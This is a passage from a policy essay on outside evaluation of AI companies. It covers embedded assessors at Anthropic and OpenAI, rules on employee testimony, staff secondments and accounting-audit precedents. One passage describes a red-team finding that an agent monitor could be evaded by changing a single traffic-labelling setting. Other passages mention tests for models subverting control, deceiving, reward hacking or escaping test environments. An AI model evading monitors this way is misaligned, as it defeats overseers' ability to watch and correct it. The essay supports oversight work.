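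Accenture, a large consultancy, also evaluates Anthropic, but the two companies are business partners. In December 2025 they announced a multi-year deal under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture formed a business group dedicated to Anthropic, and the companies launched a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products.

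This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter rules out. It may still pass Anthropic's own test, that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has so many clients that it probably doesn't depend on any single AI company, but it can still have a lot to lose. For example, Accenture and Anthropic plan joint products for banks and hospitals, so an Accenture evaluator who found Claude unsafe for those uses would hurt their own firm's sales, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation.

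There are arguments for using such a firm anyway. Accenture could survive a dispute with Anthropic more easily than a small non-profit could, and it has far more people. It could also keep its evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude projects, although the firm would still benefit from those sales. However, Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish, so the public will have less material to judge whether Accenture was too lenient with a partner.

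### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each will do.

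OpenAI and the assessor generally agree on a subject, and the assessor has some freedom within it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will choose its own searches and experiments, but only within that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Both organisations also expect METR to stress-test OpenAI's monitors again, as it did earlier this year.

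Apollo Research will test four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Writing the claims down first makes it harder for anyone to change the standard later. For example, a single clear attempt at subversion by an AI system during internal use disproves the claim that there have been none, even if the team responsible considers it a minor bug. Confirming the claim is much harder, since an evaluator who finds no attempts may have searched the wrong logs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,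 doubts that the field is ready for such exercises. Cotra argues that companies don't usually make claims precise enough to verify or falsify cleanly, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

According to Apollo Research, it has also worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming, and it will now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. That creates a self-review threat, though probably a mild one, because Apollo's earlier role was to look for weaknesses.

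Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for an embedded assessment. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will see the raw chain of thought of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

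OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for anyone who will handle secrets, but it lets the audited company help decide whether its auditor has a conflict. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which at least gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about refusing.

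Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model was trying to break out of its test environment, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete report and can hear complaints from Transluce directly. This largely meets the open letter's demand for access to the board, but the committee may face less pressure to act on a worrying report than it would if the report were public.

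Goodfire's assignment is further from an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is good evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about more than money. Still, having a client that has considered buying it gives Goodfire a larger potential conflict of interest than most fees could.

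The table compares two of these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Publication | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR's own risk assessments, with no company veto | Some sensitive information; METR may say whether its findings depended on it |
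| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with a special rule on what employees say | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information; a board committee sees everything |

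Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements and thinks the company chose credible partners, but he objects that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce agrees with him about the access, saying it is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then in November accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access".

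OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it gives each assessor what the evaluation needs. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. A short pilot is a sensible way to test whether outsiders can work safely with confidential systems. But if OpenAI decides in advance which records are relevant, its staff make many of the choices that the evaluator is there to check. An evaluator with wider access might find a problem in a log that nobody had thought to include.

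The limits may already be causing problems. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The article says Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did.

### What happens to an employee's testimony?

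Apollo's agreement has a rule about conversations with OpenAI's staff, which Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's own account. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was off for two weeks of a training run. The rule then works like this:

1. Apollo can't publish the information on the engineer's word alone.
2. Apollo can look for the gap in logs or other records, and can publish the finding if it establishes it independently.
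3. Apollo can also ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI formally confirms the gap, Apollo can publish it.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Under the rule, most staff testimony serves as a source of leads. An employee can tell Apollo where to look, but readers will see only what Apollo finds there or what the company confirms. This has some advantages, because employees sometimes misremember or exaggerate, and a company has more to lose from a false formal statement than an engineer has from a careless remark.

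However, the rule works badly for things that nobody recorded. If a monitor's failures were never logged, Apollo may be unable to establish them independently, and can then publish them only if OpenAI agrees. OpenAI will probably find it easier to confirm reassuring remarks than damaging ones. The published testimony could therefore be more favorable than what employees actually said, even if all of it is true.

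Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. If only four people knew about the gap, OpenAI can infer from a request to confirm it that one of them probably talked. Employees who remember the dismissals of October 2026 may not want to take that risk. Apollo could reduce it by asking for many attestations at once, including some on matters that no employee had raised.

Formal answers can also be wrong. Anthropic's first answer to METR in 2025 about training pressure on the chain of thought was apparently wrong, even though it was a considered response to a written checklist.

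How much a refusal tells readers depends on what Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor was off for two weeks. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the gap. OpenAI would do this 10% of the time if the gap were real, and never if it weren't. So it refuses 90% of the time in one case and 100% of the time in the other. After a refusal, the chance that the gap was real is

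0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

The reader has learned almost nothing, because a company would also refuse to confirm a problem that didn't exist.

Now suppose that Apollo asks OpenAI to attest that the monitor ran throughout. OpenAI would agree 90% of the time if this were true, and 5% of the time if it were false, perhaps because someone failed to check. After a refusal, the chance of a gap is

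0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 90%.

Apollo should therefore ask OpenAI to attest to the reassuring version of a statement wherever possible. This works only if OpenAI normally confirms reassuring statements that are true. If its lawyers refused to confirm half of them out of general caution, the chance of a gap after a refusal would be only about 66%. Apollo would also need to say in its report what it had asked, and a redaction could prevent that.

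### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The first full report from inside one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, compared with the one it had completed when it published its 2025 review. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

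The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it is an imperfect test of the new terms. METR saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it would not be surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other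 reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration.

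Because METR could read Anthropic's private documents, it could compare them with the company's public statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

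The public sentence was not false, and a tester with only the finished model could not have known that the private one was worded more hesitantly. It is harder to say whether the milder wording served Anthropic's interests. Faster research may please investors, but it can also bring a company closer to the thresholds in its own safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

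Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that a clear description of some redactions would itself have revealed sensitive information.

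Anthropic's stated reason fits the open letter's exception for intellectual property, and would be hard to dismiss at a time when many people want AI development to slow down. But its contractual right covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the letter allows, and the only limit on such a right is how the company chooses to use it.

METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about it. The experiments with accountants suggest that unconscious bias is likely when people interpret this sort of evidence. An outsider with the same data might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and another evaluator can't check without Anthropic's permission. Cotra had warned in September that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

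The uncertainty also gets lost when others report the conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened its summary with the claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters a good deal because much of a researcher's work is not well specified.

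### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay appeared on 16 September, after Amodei had named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind and before Anthropic published its terms. Its most serious objection concerns social ties. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to accountants' standards.

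METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic is the best evidence that it is not just trying to please its friends. In May 2026 METR published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and said the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. In the November review, METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

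This doesn't fully answer the objection, because nobody knows what a team without those friendships would have written. Such bias would tend to make criticisms milder without removing them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. That would cost little compared with METR's budget and would give outsiders better evidence than METR's own disclosure.

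Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money for more staff is less of a problem than it was. But people with the right expertise are scarce, and AI companies compete for them. Judging by the November assessment, a team of six can probably answer a few well-chosen questions each year. It can't watch everything Anthropic does, so its presence doesn't mean that all of Anthropic's work is being watched.

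METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges says are worth millions of dollars. METR says openly that it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Staff can't take the tokens for themselves, so the personal temptation is small, but METR would have to find the money to replace them if a company stopped supplying them.

Coefficient Giving is a major funder of non-profit work on AI, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. It had also funded a programme at the research organisation RAND that provided $10 million of METR's recent funding. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of it. METR could lose that much and continue, though the same donors may also have influence through other grants.

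Gyges ranks revocable access last among the objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know this. Without a veto, Anthropic can't suppress a report, but it doesn't have to let METR back in to write the next one. Even the open letter, whose section on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding, does not say that a company must keep admitting an evaluator whose conclusions it dislikes.

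Throwing METR out would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, because Anthropic made its commitment publicly and METR could tell everyone what had happened. A company that lets a fixed-term agreement run out risks much less, because it doesn't have to explain itself. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI ends in mid-January 2027, and the two organisations have yet to settle the details of the larger assessment they intend to begin soon afterwards. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for deeper access to OpenAI while it writes its report on the company.

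## What forms can secondments and exchange programmes take?

Auditors could depend less on a company's staff if they borrowed people with inside knowledge of an AI company, or sent their own employees to learn at one before an audit began.

A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, after which the person normally returns to their original employer. An exchange programme is a standing arrangement under which organisations post staff to one another on agreed terms. Five forms could be used for AI audits, and the table compares them with permanent hiring and embedded evaluation. The terms and lengths shown for the five forms are plausible examples, not taken from actual programmes.

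| Arrangement | Who employs and pays | Who directs the work | Length | Right to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff posted to an auditor | The company; the auditor may repay some of the salary | The auditor | 6 to 12 months | Yes, to the company |
| Auditor staff posted to a company to learn | The auditor | A company manager | 3 to 6 months | Yes, to the auditor |
| Company staff posted to a government institute | The company; the government may repay some of the salary | The institute | 1 to 2 years | Yes, to the company |
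| Two-way swap | Each organisation pays its own person | The host | 6 to 12 months | Yes, for both people |
| Expert pool | A third body pays for each assignment; most experts keep another job | The third body, or an auditor it appoints | Weeks or months at a time | Not needed, if the expert keeps the other job |
| Permanent hire from a company | The auditor | The auditor | Open-ended | No |
| Embedded evaluator | The auditor | The auditor | Days to open-ended | Not needed; the job is with the auditor |

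### The five forms

Suppose an engineer who runs the monitoring system at an AI company spends nine months with a non-profit evaluator. The evaluator gains someone who knows how monitors tend to fail and what companies usually log, so it no longer has to take a company's word for what is normal. But the engineer still has company shares, friends at the company and a job to go back to. People with a stake in the audit already answer the evaluator's questions, and now another helps write its report. If the company keeps paying the engineer's salary, the evaluator may also come to depend on the free help, much as METR could on its free tokens.

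An evaluator could instead join a company team for a few months, do ordinary work for it, and return with a good understanding of how the company trains and monitors its models. This way of acquiring inside knowledge probably creates less conflict of interest, because the evaluator's salary and career still depend on the auditor. The main threats are familiarity and self-review. Someone who helped build a monitor, for example, shouldn't assess it a few months later. The company also gets several months to assess the evaluator as a possible recruit. The evaluator would need permission to use what they had learned, since a strict confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a serious flaw they knew about.

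A company could also lend staff to a government institute, which doesn't rely on the company for money and may have legal powers that a non-profit lacks. The institute would learn how companies build and test their models, and would need less of their help to design its own tests. This risks regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), institutes can work more closely with companies if they leave regulation to other agencies. By the same reasoning, a company secondee could do less harm in an institute that only develops tests than in one that can block a model's release. However, regulators may later adopt those tests, and a secondee who helped write them could have made them easy for their company to pass.

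In a two-way swap, the auditor gets an engineer and the company gets an evaluator, so both keep the same headcount. The auditor learns from the engineer during the swap and from its own evaluator afterwards. But the swap matters much more to the auditor, because losing one person would affect a small organisation such as METR far more than Anthropic. A company that disliked a report could recall its engineer halfway through the next audit, giving it another way to pressure the auditor.

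In an expert pool, a third body such as a public agency keeps a list of qualified people and assigns them to audits. This removes a conflict that the other forms leave in place, because neither the company nor an auditor that wants repeat business chooses who does the work. The experts bring methods from many places, but they may know little about the particular company and may have other clients or employers. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) discusses an expert group to help enforce the EU's law on online platforms, and warns that including industry members would risk corporate capture. It also notes that some academics are affiliated with law firms, and recommends requiring them to disclose such interests.

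### Permanent hiring and embedded evaluation

If the auditor hires the engineer permanently, the AI company no longer pays them and has no job waiting for them, which removes the most obvious problem with a secondment. But the engineer may still have friends at the company, take pride in their past work there and own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI companies are private, which makes it hard for former employees to sell their shares at short notice.

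Hiring has practical drawbacks too. An engineer willing to spend nine months at a non-profit may not accept a non-profit salary permanently. A permanent hire also does not return to the company, where a secondee could show colleagues what an auditor needs and persuade them to keep better records.

Embedded evaluation and learning secondments are easy to confuse because both place an auditor's employee inside the company. An embedded evaluator, however, is there to judge the company and owes it no work, while a learning secondee works for a company manager. If an embedded evaluator finds a monitor switched off, they report it to the auditor, which can investigate and may be able to publish its findings. A learning secondee would report it to their company manager and may have no right to tell anyone else. A borrowed company engineer may do real audit work but is still the company's employee.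 An auditor could embed an expert from a pool, but the pool only determines who supplies the expert. The expert would still need an embedded evaluator's access and right to report.

### How soon does inside knowledge go out of date?

Some of what a secondee knows will be useless within weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audit findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to lose their value, because models change and people discover new ways around their safeguards. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, last longer, and findings about governance, such as who can delay a release, last longest.

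A secondee's knowledge probably goes out of date in much the same order. Gomez and colleagues, citing figures from 2024, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a nine-month posting would span two or three releases. By the end, the secondee's knowledge of how the newest model behaves would come from colleagues or the press. Their knowledge of the logging system might still be mostly right, and they would probably still know whose objections can delay a release.

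General skill lasts longer than any of these. An engineer who has watched several monitors fail will know where to look for weaknesses in the next one, even at a different company.

The knowledge an engineer brings to an auditor starts to go out of date the day they leave the company. An evaluator on a learning secondment returns with fresher knowledge, but the auditor has to use it soon or send someone again. A standing exchange could keep that knowledge current, but it would create a permanent group of people with divided loyalties. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so for the fastest-changing questions even a recent secondee's knowledge is a poor substitute for current access.

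### Would auditors need fewer interested helpers?

The main argument for exchanges is that auditors who know how AI companies work can rely less on employees who have something to lose. METR's first embedded assessment lends this some support. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. One flaw, according to Charnock and colleagues, was that the monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could avoid it entirely by changing the single setting that controlled the label. METR said some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor without that knowledge might have found such flaws only if an employee had pointed them out, and the employee best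 placed to do so may well have designed the monitor.

The same case also weakens the argument for secondments, because METR found the flaws with an embedded evaluator and did not need to borrow an Anthropic engineer. If three weeks inside a company is enough to find such flaws, better access may give auditors most of the benefit of secondments.

Inside knowledge also replaces some kinds of help better than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor would normally put 60 questions to a company's staff:

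- 25 ask where records are or what internal terms mean. A recent insider on the audit team could answer 20 of them.
- 20 ask how to interpret a result. The insider could answer 10.
- 15 ask about things nobody wrote down, or whether a list is complete. The insider could answer none, because the answers depend on what has happened since they left.

The auditor now has 30 questions for staff instead of 60, but the 15 it can't check against any record make up half of the total instead of a quarter. The insider has mostly spared the auditor the safer questions, where a misleading answer would probably have been discovered anyway.

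A better argument is that inside knowledge makes auditors harder to mislead. In 2025, Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure on the chain of thought only after METR asked for more detail. An evaluator who had run training at an AI company might have known how easily such pressure arises by accident and asked for the detail straight away. Someone who has done the job can also better judge when an answer seems too simple, even for the 15 questions that only current staff can answer.

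An engineer seconded to an auditor also has to keep the company's trade secrets from the auditor, unless the company agrees otherwise. A written secondment agreement could at least set out what the engineer may discuss. After the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026, that may matter a lot to an employee who wants to help an auditor without risking their job.

Even with such an agreement, secondments would still leave the auditor open to capture. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists several subtle ways in which an industry can capture its regulators, including regulators' dependence on the industry for information and the overlap between the two sides' professional networks. Secondments reduce that dependence by increasing the overlap.

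### Which company should a secondee audit?

A secondee from an AI company is most useful in an audit of that company, because they know its systems, jargon and people, but they also have the most to lose there. In an earlier example, an evaluator who hoped for a company job stood to lose $45,000 in expectation by writing a harsh report. Suppose a secondee has a 95% chance of returning to a job worth the same extra $900,000 over three years, and a harsh report would cut that chance to 80%. The expected loss is 0.15 × $900,000 = $135,000, three times as much, not counting any shares.

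A firm contractual right to return would protect the secondee's job, but it couldn't guarantee promotions, interesting projects or future grants of shares. It would also keep the secondee aware throughout the posting that their future lies with their original employer.

Current rules may not deal well with engineers who resign from a company with a promise of re-employment. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises its employment check for missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These engineers have both a recent job at the company and something very close to a pending offer, so a company could use this arrangement as an informal secondment that the check would miss.

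To avoid this problem, auditors could use secondees only on audits of companies other than their employers. But someone from a rival has interests too, and the direction of their bias is harder to predict. A damaging report could win customers for the secondee's employer. But suppose the audited company and the secondee's employer both read only 5% of their agents' transcripts. Criticising this in the report would embarrass both companies, so the secondee has a reason to let it pass. Readers can at least guess that someone auditing their own employer will tend to be lenient, but they can't easily correct for a rival's bias, which might make some findings too harsh and others too lenient.

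The audited company would also reasonably object to showing its secrets to a competitor's employee. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins the developer they assessed or one of its competitors, but a secondee from a competitor is already due to return there on a set date.

Secondees could instead stay out of audits. They could teach evaluators how training runs work, help to write better questionnaires, or try to break a new test before the auditor uses it. The auditor would lose their detailed knowledge of a particular company, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly and causes most of the conflict. General skills stay useful for longer, and the secondees' loyalties matter less when they teach them, because evaluators can check what they learn against other sources.

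A secondee in a teaching role could still take information back to their company. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test questions without consent, because a company that knows the questions can prepare for them. An engineer who has spent months helping to improve those tests will still know them after returning to the company. The auditor would have to withhold some tests from the secondee or replace them afterwards.

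### Who has proposed exchanges for AI?

A limited search found no programme under which an AI company lends staff to an outside auditor. The search did not cover government institutes in the United States, Japan or the EU, so it may have missed some schemes. Published work on AI oversight has mostly discussed the shortage of expertise and the danger of capture, and has proposed other ways to bring in experts.

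*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that regulators often need expertise from the technological frontier, which private companies often occupy, and that rules based on those companies' expertise may end up favouring them. It recommended institutions that can limit and challenge private influence, along with detailed input from academia and civil society.

A year later, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) came closer to proposing an exchange in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They studied nine auditing regimes in other industries and estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of staff. Some audits might need up to a dozen people to investigate a single threat. They suggested that the public body could handle sudden increases in demand by keeping "a pool of accredited AI auditing experts from academia or private sectors". Framework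 agreements, which settle the general terms of work in advance, could help it appoint them quickly. This is a basic version of the expert pool, though the proposal leaves open whether people who still work for AI companies could join.

Expertise can also move in the opposite direction, into the company. One option Gomez and colleagues consider for a company's internal audit function is a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This might improve the company's own checks, but the audit would still be internal.

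Brundage and colleagues, who address the position of company staff most directly, want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Taken literally, this would rule out an ordinary secondment, in which someone goes straight from the company to the auditor and straight back. But they recognise that experts are scarce. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many, they say, recent company employees could work as subcontractors "with a very specific technical remit" instead of leading audits. They also say that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that other team members should disclose any they hold.

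A subcontractor of this kind is fairly similar to a secondee with a narrow job, except that they have left the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work, but they say this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules and that making lead auditors sign their findings may help. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do audits. Academics would know less about how AI companies work, but many would have less to lose by criticising one.

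In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues took a similar position. They suggested that auditors rotate staff between successive reviews and observe cooling-off periods. But they opposed a blanket ban on people with past connections to AI companies, because too few people have the necessary expertise. They put more weight on disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their seriousness.

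Auditors seem to have relied on hiring. METR's *June 2026 progress report* mentions recruits from leading PhD programmes and contractors who became full-time employees. When UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff, it said they included "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It now has more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in companies, universities and non-profits. In describing them, it doesn't say whether any are on loan from a company or have a right to return to one.

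Some people return to AI companies from auditors without a formal scheme, as Jasmine Wang did when she went back to OpenAI from UK AISI. These moves transfer much of the same knowledge as an exchange programme would. But someone who changes jobs may not know that they will return, so nobody can plan around the conflict. With a secondment, the return date is known from the start, so the auditor can decide which work to keep the person away from.

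## What happened when auditors and audited firms shared or exchanged staff?

AI auditing has no staff exchange old enough to learn from, but staff have moved between accounting firms, their clients and their regulators for decades. Some of these arrangements continue, and one set of moves ended in criminal charges. Researchers have also measured how a former job, or the hope of a new one, affects people's judgment.

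### Lending staff to an audit client

Companies sometimes ask their auditor to lend them an accountant, for example when a tax specialist leaves at a busy time. The auditor earns a fee and learns more about the company. But the accountant spends months working for the company's managers, then returns to a firm whose job is to check those managers' figures.

IESBA warns that such loans can create self-review, advocacy and familiarity threats. Its ethics code allows a loan only on four conditions:

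- It lasts a short time.
- The accountant takes on no management responsibilities, and the client directs and supervises the work.
- The firm removes any threat to its independence or reduces it to an acceptable level.
- The accountant does nothing that the code forbids the firm to do for the client.

After lending an accountant to a client, the firm might keep them off the audit team, or at least away from anything they worked on at the client. But IESBA accepts that there is often no adequate safeguard if the loan has tied the firm too closely to the views and interests of the client's managers.

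The Financial Reporting Council's old UK standard, in force from 2011, set similar conditions. Staff returning from a loan to a client could not audit their own work for at least the first audit afterwards. To decide how long to keep this restriction, firms had to weigh what the person had learned about the client against the threat to independence, which grew with the length of the loan and the person's seniority on the audit. Anyone who sends an AI evaluator to learn at a company faces the same trade-off.

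The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies and their auditors, is stricter. It forbids an auditor to act as a client's employee, even temporarily, and looks mainly at how much control the client has over the person. According to *SEC Institutes Administrative Proceedings Against KPMG For Auditor Independence Violations* (Kess, Kelley and Cohn, 2014), a firm risks its independence if its staff routinely work under the client's managers, alongside the client's employees and in much the same role.

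So the SEC objects to the supervision that IESBA requires, and each has a real danger in mind. If the accountant makes their own decisions at the client, the audit firm may later have to check its own employee's decisions. If the client's managers make the decisions, the accountant spends months taking orders from the people the firm audits. A staff loan that avoids both problems is hard to design.

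Under the SEC's approach, an AI evaluator could not spend three months working for a manager at a company their employer audits. An evaluator embedded at the company would probably be acceptable, even sitting beside its staff, because they would still take direction from the auditor.

The rules are even stricter for people who move from the client to the auditor. IESBA bars anyone from the audit team who was a director of the client, or had significant influence over its accounts, during the period under audit. The old UK standard barred such people from influencing the audit for two years after they left the client. The standard also prohibited a firm from employing someone for audit work while the audited company employed them. An AI company's engineer on secondment to an auditor is still employed by the company, so a similar ban would keep them out of any audit of it.

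The engineer would also pose a self-interest threat under the rule IESBA applies to auditors looking for a new job. The threat arises when an audit team member knows that they will, or might, join the client, as a secondee does from the first day. The firm can deal with it by taking that person off the team.

Large accounting firms can tolerate these rules because they have thousands of other people to assign to the audit. At an evaluator as small as METR, excluding one person with the right experience could leave the team without it.

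### The 2014 case against KPMG

KPMG is one of the "Big Four" accounting firms that dominate auditing, along with Deloitte, EY and PwC. In January 2014 it settled charges that it had broken the SEC's independence rules with three audit clients between 2007 and 2011. Part of the case, as set out in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2014), concerned an employee whom KPMG had loaned out.

A senior tax lawyer at an affiliate of one KPMG client took early retirement in August 2007, leaving the affiliate with no one to do the job. After discussing the vacancy with the affiliate, KPMG hired the lawyer in November and immediately lent them back. The lawyer did essentially the same work as before, under the same supervisor, and had no other duties at KPMG. They argued the affiliate's case to customs officials, travelled to several European countries on its behalf, and joined discussions about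 the structure of its European business. The lawyer also kept shares in the client. KPMG had supplied 1,897 hours of work by the time it ended the arrangement in December 2008.

Changing employers had altered almost nothing in practice except who paid this person. An AI company and a friendly auditor could move staff in either direction in a similar way, so a rule based only on who formally employs someone would be easy to get around.

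The second client came under the control of a financial services firm that was buying other services from KPMG, including loaned bookkeepers. The client disclosed the connection in every annual report, with a diagram, yet KPMG's audit teams overlooked it for about five years. Even a large firm with an independence department can miss a publicly disclosed conflict. At the third client, KPMG knew when it became the auditor that it was doing bookkeeping and payroll for affiliates, and it planned to stop within about four months. It considered the work too minor to matter, but the SEC's rules made no exception for minor work or for a transition period.

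KPMG paid about $8.2 million without admitting or denying the findings. Only $1.8 million of this was a penalty, and the rest was forfeited fees plus interest.

The SEC also looked at a more ordinary practice, closer to the secondments an AI auditor might consider. For several years KPMG had lent tax staff to audit clients for up to six months at a time. Davis Polk's *Auditor independence spotlight* says that the clients' managers supervised them and evaluated their performance, and that they did the same work as the clients' own employees. The SEC (2014) brought no action over these loans, but published a separate report warning that such arrangements appeared inconsistent with its rules, even though the staff were junior, did routine work and stayed on KPMG's payroll.

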